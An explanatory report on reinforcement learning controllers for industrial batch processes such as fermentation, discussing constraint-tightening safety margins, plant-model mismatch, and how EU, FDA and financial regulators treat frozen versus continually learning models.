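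The main alternative to reinforcement learning is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program uses equations that describe the process to work out the best plan for the rest of the batch, carries out the first step of that plan, measures the result and plans again. Reinforcement learning does most of this computing in advance, by training a policy in a simulator.

*AI-Based Optimal Batch Control for Industrial Penicillin Fermentation Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how much training a policy can need. The policy, trained with soft actor-critic, used 16 measurements to set seven controls every 12 minutes. Over 30 simulated test batches, it averaged 3,810 kg of penicillin per batch, compared with 2,552 kg for operator control and 3,517 kg for a controller that relied on an expensive optical sensor. Its yields also varied least. But training took 10,000 batches of about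 nine and a half days each, which would take roughly 260 years in a real fermenter.

Real data are much scarcer. According to the University of Maryland's *New reinforcement learning framework for biophamaceutical manufacturing*, a controller in this industry may have to rely on ten or fewer earlier experiments. Developers therefore depend on simulators, which differ from the real plant. Engineers call this difference "plant-model mismatch", and it means the controller faces a changed environment from its first day of use.

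### A controller that allows for errors in its simulator

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) presents a policy designed for this situation. The policy controls a process that grows microalgae to produce lutein, a yellow pigment. Lutein isn't a typical drug, but the control problem is much the same.

The state consists of the concentrations of algae, nitrate (the nutrient) and lutein. Once a day for six days, the policy sets the nitrate inflow and the light intensity. The reward is mostly the amount of lutein at the end, with small deductions for leftover nitrate and for abrupt changes in the controls. Three limits apply throughout:

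- at most 2.6 grams of algae per litre, because algae are a by-product that uses up raw material
- at least 150 milligrams of nitrate per litre, to protect growth (the published formula has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint)
- at most 1.67 milligrams of lutein per gram of algae

The researchers wanted a batch to break any of these limits with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent.

They built the simulator from 32 batches with different settings, using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean, and the variance grows as the conditions move away from the data. Mowbray and colleagues used this variance twice. They subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was unsure, which keeps the policy close to conditions that the 32 batches covered. They also used it to set a safety margin for each limit. In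 simplified form, the score for one step is

reward − ζ · (model variance) − κ · max(0, predicted value + margin − limit)

where ζ and κ are large constants. They trained the policy on this score with PPO.

The final test used a "real" plant that was also a simulation. It followed the original equations, with parameters that varied by about 5 per cent from batch to batch. The researchers ran 500 batches and compared the policy with two standard methods, a plan calculated in advance and MPC:

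| | Average score | Batches within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, in its own simulator | 15.29 | 100% |
| Learned policy, on the "real" plant | 15.23 | 100% |
| Plan calculated in advance | 16.6 to 16.7 | 5 to 7% |
| MPC | 11.58 | 15% |

The policy performed almost as well on the plant as in its simulator. The advance plan scored about 9 per cent higher but nearly always broke a limit. MPC often failed to find any plan that satisfied the limits, and its score varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4.

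This is a good result for the policy, but the comparison favoured it. Both rival methods used the exact equations but assumed that the parameters never varied, so neither kept a safety margin. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that newer versions of MPC allow for uncertainty. They expect their method to be competitive with those versions but didn't test them. Even 500 batches without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 0.6 per cent, six times the target. The results also describe only one final policy, so they don't show how much another training run would differ.

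The mismatch in this test was mild too. Mowbray and colleagues describe 5 per cent as a common lower bound for such processes. They also warn that the policy would probably do worse if a batch started in conditions unlike those in training. A contaminated tank or a faulty sensor would be a larger change than any they simulated.

### What a safety margin costs

Engineers call this use of margins constraint tightening. The controller treats the limit as stricter than it is, so that ordinary variation rarely carries the process over the real one. Suppose the concentration of algae varies around its planned value with a standard deviation of 0.05 grams per litre and follows a normal distribution. For a single measurement against the limit of 2.6, the trade-off is:

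| Margin | Planned concentration | Chance of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2.55 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.3% |
| 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.13% |

Each further 0.05 gives up about the same amount of growth, but the first step prevents far more violations than the last.

The table depends on the normal distribution. Mowbray and colleagues start from a formula that holds for any distribution with a known variance:

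margin = √((1 − p) / p) · standard deviation

Here p is the permitted chance of breaking one limit. Dividing 0.1 per cent among three limits gives a p of about 0.00033 and a margin of about 55 standard deviations. In the example, that would be 2.7 grams per litre, more than the limit itself. Under a normal distribution, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough. The researchers therefore multiply each margin by a factor between 0 and 1, train a policy, count violations in the simulator and adjust the factor. This recovers most of the lost yield, but the protection again depends on the simulator.

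*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) measured the effect of the margin by training policies with and without one on a simulated process that makes phycocyanin, a blue pigment that interests drug companies. In one case study, the developers knew the equations but not the exact parameters, and in the other they had only the data from eight batches.

| | Batches within limits | Final product |
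|---|---|---|
| Known equations, no margin | 51% | 0.167 |
| Known equations, with margin | 100% | 0.163 |
| Eight batches of data, no margin | 24% | 0.171 |
| Eight batches of data, with margin | 97% | 0.153 |

The margin reduced the amount of product by 2 per cent in the first case and 11 per cent in the second. One likely reason for the difference is that predictions from a model built on eight batches are less certain, so the policy has to stay further from the limits. If so, better data would increase the yield.

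Whether the margin is worth the lost output depends on what happens to a batch that breaks a limit. If the company had to discard every such batch, the second policy without a margin would deliver about 0.24 × 0.171 = 0.04 units of usable product per batch, and the one with a margin would deliver about 0.97 × 0.153 = 0.15. If a violation only wasted some nitrate, the company might prefer a smaller margin.

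### How close these controllers are to production

There seems to be no public record of a reinforcement learning controller in commercial drug production. According to the penicillin study, the industry has been slow to adopt advanced control of any kind because of regulatory restrictions. Bioprocess Online (2025) described one platform for advanced bioreactor control that was still running outside good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines for sale. That platform may not use reinforcement learning.

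Other industries have gone further. The Japanese control systems maker Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, a chemical company, had formally adopted Yokogawa's reinforcement learning program to control a distillation column. The program ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 and then, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of a year. The companies say it kept product quality stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The program relies on kernel functions, an older technique than deep networks, so it isn't deep reinforcement learning.

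The closest case with living cells is an outdoor algae reactor. Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, trained a policy to regulate the reactor's acidity, first by copying the reactor's ordinary controller. The policy then retrained a little every day on new data. In simulation, it had 8 per cent less total error than the ordinary controller and moved the controls 54 per cent less. It then ran the real reactor for eight days.

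### Frozen or still learning

The ENEOS controller stayed the same after engineers modified the plant, while the algae controller changed daily. Each approach has a characteristic weakness.

A frozen policy can become outdated. Suppose the controller in the earlier example keeps a margin of 0.15, so it breaks the limit 0.13 per cent of the time. The cells then gradually grow faster, and each month the actual concentration rises a further 0.02 above the planned one. After five months only 0.05 of the margin is left, and the chance of breaking the limit is 16 per cent. The software has not changed, and the original test report is still accurate for the conditions at the time.

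A policy that keeps learning could correct for this, but it would soon differ from the one the manufacturer tested. If a manufacturer runs 300 test batches without a violation, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below 1 per cent, but only for the parameters it tested. After a daily update, it would need another 300 batches to reach the same conclusion about the new policy, and by then the policy would have changed again. Even a small update may change a deep network's choices in many unrelated states.

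One compromise is to collect data while a frozen policy runs, train a new version separately, test it and then replace the old one. *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization* (2019) describes a policy that trains on a simplified model and then improves through further runs on the plant, which was also simulated. A manufacturer could insert a test and a formal approval between these rounds of training. Another compromise is to let the policy learn freely but use separate software to enforce hard limits on its actions. Drug regulators have mostly favoured the first compromise and financial regulators the second.

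### The EU's draft Annex 22

The strictest text is *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the European GMP rules. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published the draft in July 2025. It concerns AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A program that controls a bioreactor's feed would normally be critical, because the feed affects the quality of the drug.

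Two conditions matter most for reinforcement learning. The model must be static, which the draft's glossary defines as having all its parameters fixed. Models that "continuously and automatically learn" during use should not be used in critical applications. The model must also be deterministic, so that identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

The second condition is easy to meet. PPO trains a policy that samples its actions at random, but Mowbray and colleagues made theirs deterministic in testing by always taking the most probable action. It is less clear whether their policy meets the first condition. Its parameters are fixed, so it fits the glossary's definition of a static model. But it is a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier measurements within a batch, and elsewhere the draft describes static models as ones that don't adapt their performance by incorporating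 new data, so an inspector could read the condition either way.

The draft's requirements for test data may be a greater obstacle. Test data should represent the full range of real conditions, and the draft discourages artificially generated data unless the manufacturer can fully justify them. A manufacturer can meet these requirements for a camera system that accepts or rejects vials by photographing thousands of vials and checking the system's decisions. A new controller that sets feed rates is harder to test, because recorded batches don't show what would have happened if it had chosen different rates. Researchers face the same difficulty with sepsis records. The manufacturer would have to justify a simulator or pay for many real test batches.

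The draft lets a manufacturer change a model after evaluating whether the change calls for a new test, but the manufacturer must justify any decision not to retest. It must also monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data the model was tested for, which is the draft's main protection against a frozen model becoming outdated. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

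None of this is in force yet. The consultation ended in October 2025. In February, the European Medicines Agency said that it had drawn about 1,300 comments and that a final text should follow by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency was also reassessing the exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models and called a workshop for the end of June 2026 to discuss safeguards that might replace it. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could change.

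### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical devices differently, and these include much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

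In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that plans for modifying AI software in medical devices include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers modifications that the software makes automatically as well as ones that people make, so it leaves room for a device that keeps learning.

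For example, the plan for an insulin-dosing program might allow it to retrain every month on new glucose readings, as long as doses stay within the authorised range. Each new version would have to keep simulated patients in the target glucose range for at least as long as the current version does, without causing more low readings. If the new version failed, the program would revert to the old one. The plan would not cover use in a new group of patients, such as children. In effect, the FDA would be approving both the first policy and the procedure that produces later ones.

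The quality of such a plan depends on its test. If a developer tests the program on the same 200 simulated patients every month, it may gradually overfit to them, just as a trading agent can overfit to a backtest that its developer keeps reusing.

These plans apply to devices, not to the equipment in a drug plant. For drugs, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions about safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers manufacturing but not drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to a program like REINVENT. The draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question and the model's exact role, then judges the risk by how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It then plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

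In one of the FDA's examples, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. An error could have serious consequences, but the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials, so the decision doesn't rest on the model alone. A bioreactor controller with no independent check would need much stronger evidence.

Unlike Annex 22, the FDA's draft has no general exclusion of models that adapt themselves. Under the draft, companies should monitor a model over its life, handle changes through their existing quality systems, and report changes to the FDA where the rules on manufacturing changes require it. The two regulators jointly published principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026. But a company that sells the same drug in both markets would probably design its controller for the stricter rule.

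### Testing and halting trading algorithms

Financial rules focus on what an algorithm could do to the market. The main European text, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm learns. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the trading venue's rules and doesn't contribute to disorderly markets. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading.

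The firm must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits on such things as the number of securities, the size of orders and the positions it can build up. Each year it must review its systems and check that they could handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Whenever it is trading, the firm also needs automatic limits on the price, value and number of orders, monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds, and a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

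The regulation doesn't prohibit continued learning, but if a policy adjusts its parameters after every trade, it's unclear when an update becomes substantial. Each of a thousand updates might seem too small to need a test, yet together they might produce a very different strategy. A firm could compare the current policy with the last tested one on a fixed set of market situations, and retest once their orders differ by more than a set amount.

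The central safeguard in the US is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't simply trust a client's algorithm.

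The best-known case under this rule is that of the broker Knight Capital, and it involved no learning system. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the flag switched that function on again. The function kept sending orders because, after an earlier software change, it could no longer detect when a client's order was complete. While handling 212 client orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades.

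Knight's code would have met Annex 22's requirement that models be static and deterministic. It failed because an update reached only part of the system, and nobody had tested the combination of old and new code that traded that morning. This supports strict change control, but it also shows that the software around a frozen algorithm can still change.

Hard limits would have helped more. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control over orders. By the time trading stopped, the firm held roughly $6.6 billion in unwanted positions. An enforced limit could have stopped the orders early even if no one knew what was causing them, and it would protect against an unstable neural network in the same way.

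### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks also follow guidance on the models they use to make decisions, such as credit scoring and hedging models. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the three federal bank regulators issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, then compares its outputs with real outcomes and watches for changes in products, clients or markets. If performance deteriorates, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. How often the bank validates a model depends partly on how often the model changes, so a continually learning model is acceptable in principle but would need more frequent checks. The regulators also ask banks to consider the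 combined risk of models that share data or methods, which matters if several trading policies could fail together.

The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but covers other AI. The footnote excluding them doesn't define "agentic". The regulators probably mean systems built on language models, but every reinforcement learning policy is an agent in the technical sense, so a bank could argue about whether the exclusion covers its trading policy. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including both excluded kinds, which may settle the question.

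### Does a ban on continued learning make systems safer?

The main argument for a ban is that a controller that keeps learning is harder to test and investigate. A test result applies only to the version tested. After a bad batch, investigators can rerun a frozen controller on the recorded measurements and see exactly why it acted as it did. They could do the same with a learning controller if the company had stored every version, but the company could not have tested every version beforehand.

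A policy can also learn a rule that fails outside the setting where it was trained. An article in Pharmaceutical Online by a compliance consultant describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of production problems at several sites. Its developers had trained it at a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every problem as medium or low, although some should have been high. Staff approved the ratings because each one looked plausible, and the consultant found the pattern only by comparing several months of results.

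Continued learning corrects errors only if the feedback reveals them. The tool failed in an environment it hadn't trained in, which seems to count against freezing models, but a version that kept learning from the staff's approvals would have received months of confirmation that its ratings were right. A bioreactor's controller gets fairly good feedback on acidity within minutes, but an impurity may show up only in a laboratory test after the batch is finished.

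At the February meeting with EMA, drug industry associations asked for a more flexible, risk-based approach that could allow generative AI even in critical applications if the safeguards were strong enough. Their recorded request did not mention controllers that keep learning, though a risk-based rule could cover those too. EMA took no position on the request, but said that regulation should enable responsible innovation without unnecessary administrative burden and that companies remain responsible for complying.

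The best objection to a ban is that it can leave an outdated policy in place. If every new version requires months of tests and paperwork, a manufacturer may put off an update that would make its product safer, or keep such wide margins that it loses a tenth of its yield. The seriousness of this problem depends on whether conditions change faster than a company can test a new version. By the companies' own account, the ENEOS controller apparently needed no changes for most of a year, and if drug plants are similar, a ban would do them little harm. Regular retraining is more valuable in a market, where a pattern may reverse within weeks.

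Mistakes are also easier to stop in trading than in drug manufacturing. A trading firm can cap each order and cancel all open orders within seconds, so it can tolerate a policy last tested the day before. Software can cap the feed rate in a bioreactor, but cells left without nutrients overnight may not recover. Stricter rules for drug manufacturing therefore seem reasonable, although this difference doesn't require excluding models that keep learning altogether. A controller that adjusts itself only within a narrow, pre-tested range, under a plan like the FDA's for devices, might be safer than one that never adjusts. A manufacturer could test this by running two identical reactors for a year on a product not meant for patients, one with a frozen policy and one with a policy that learns within such a range.
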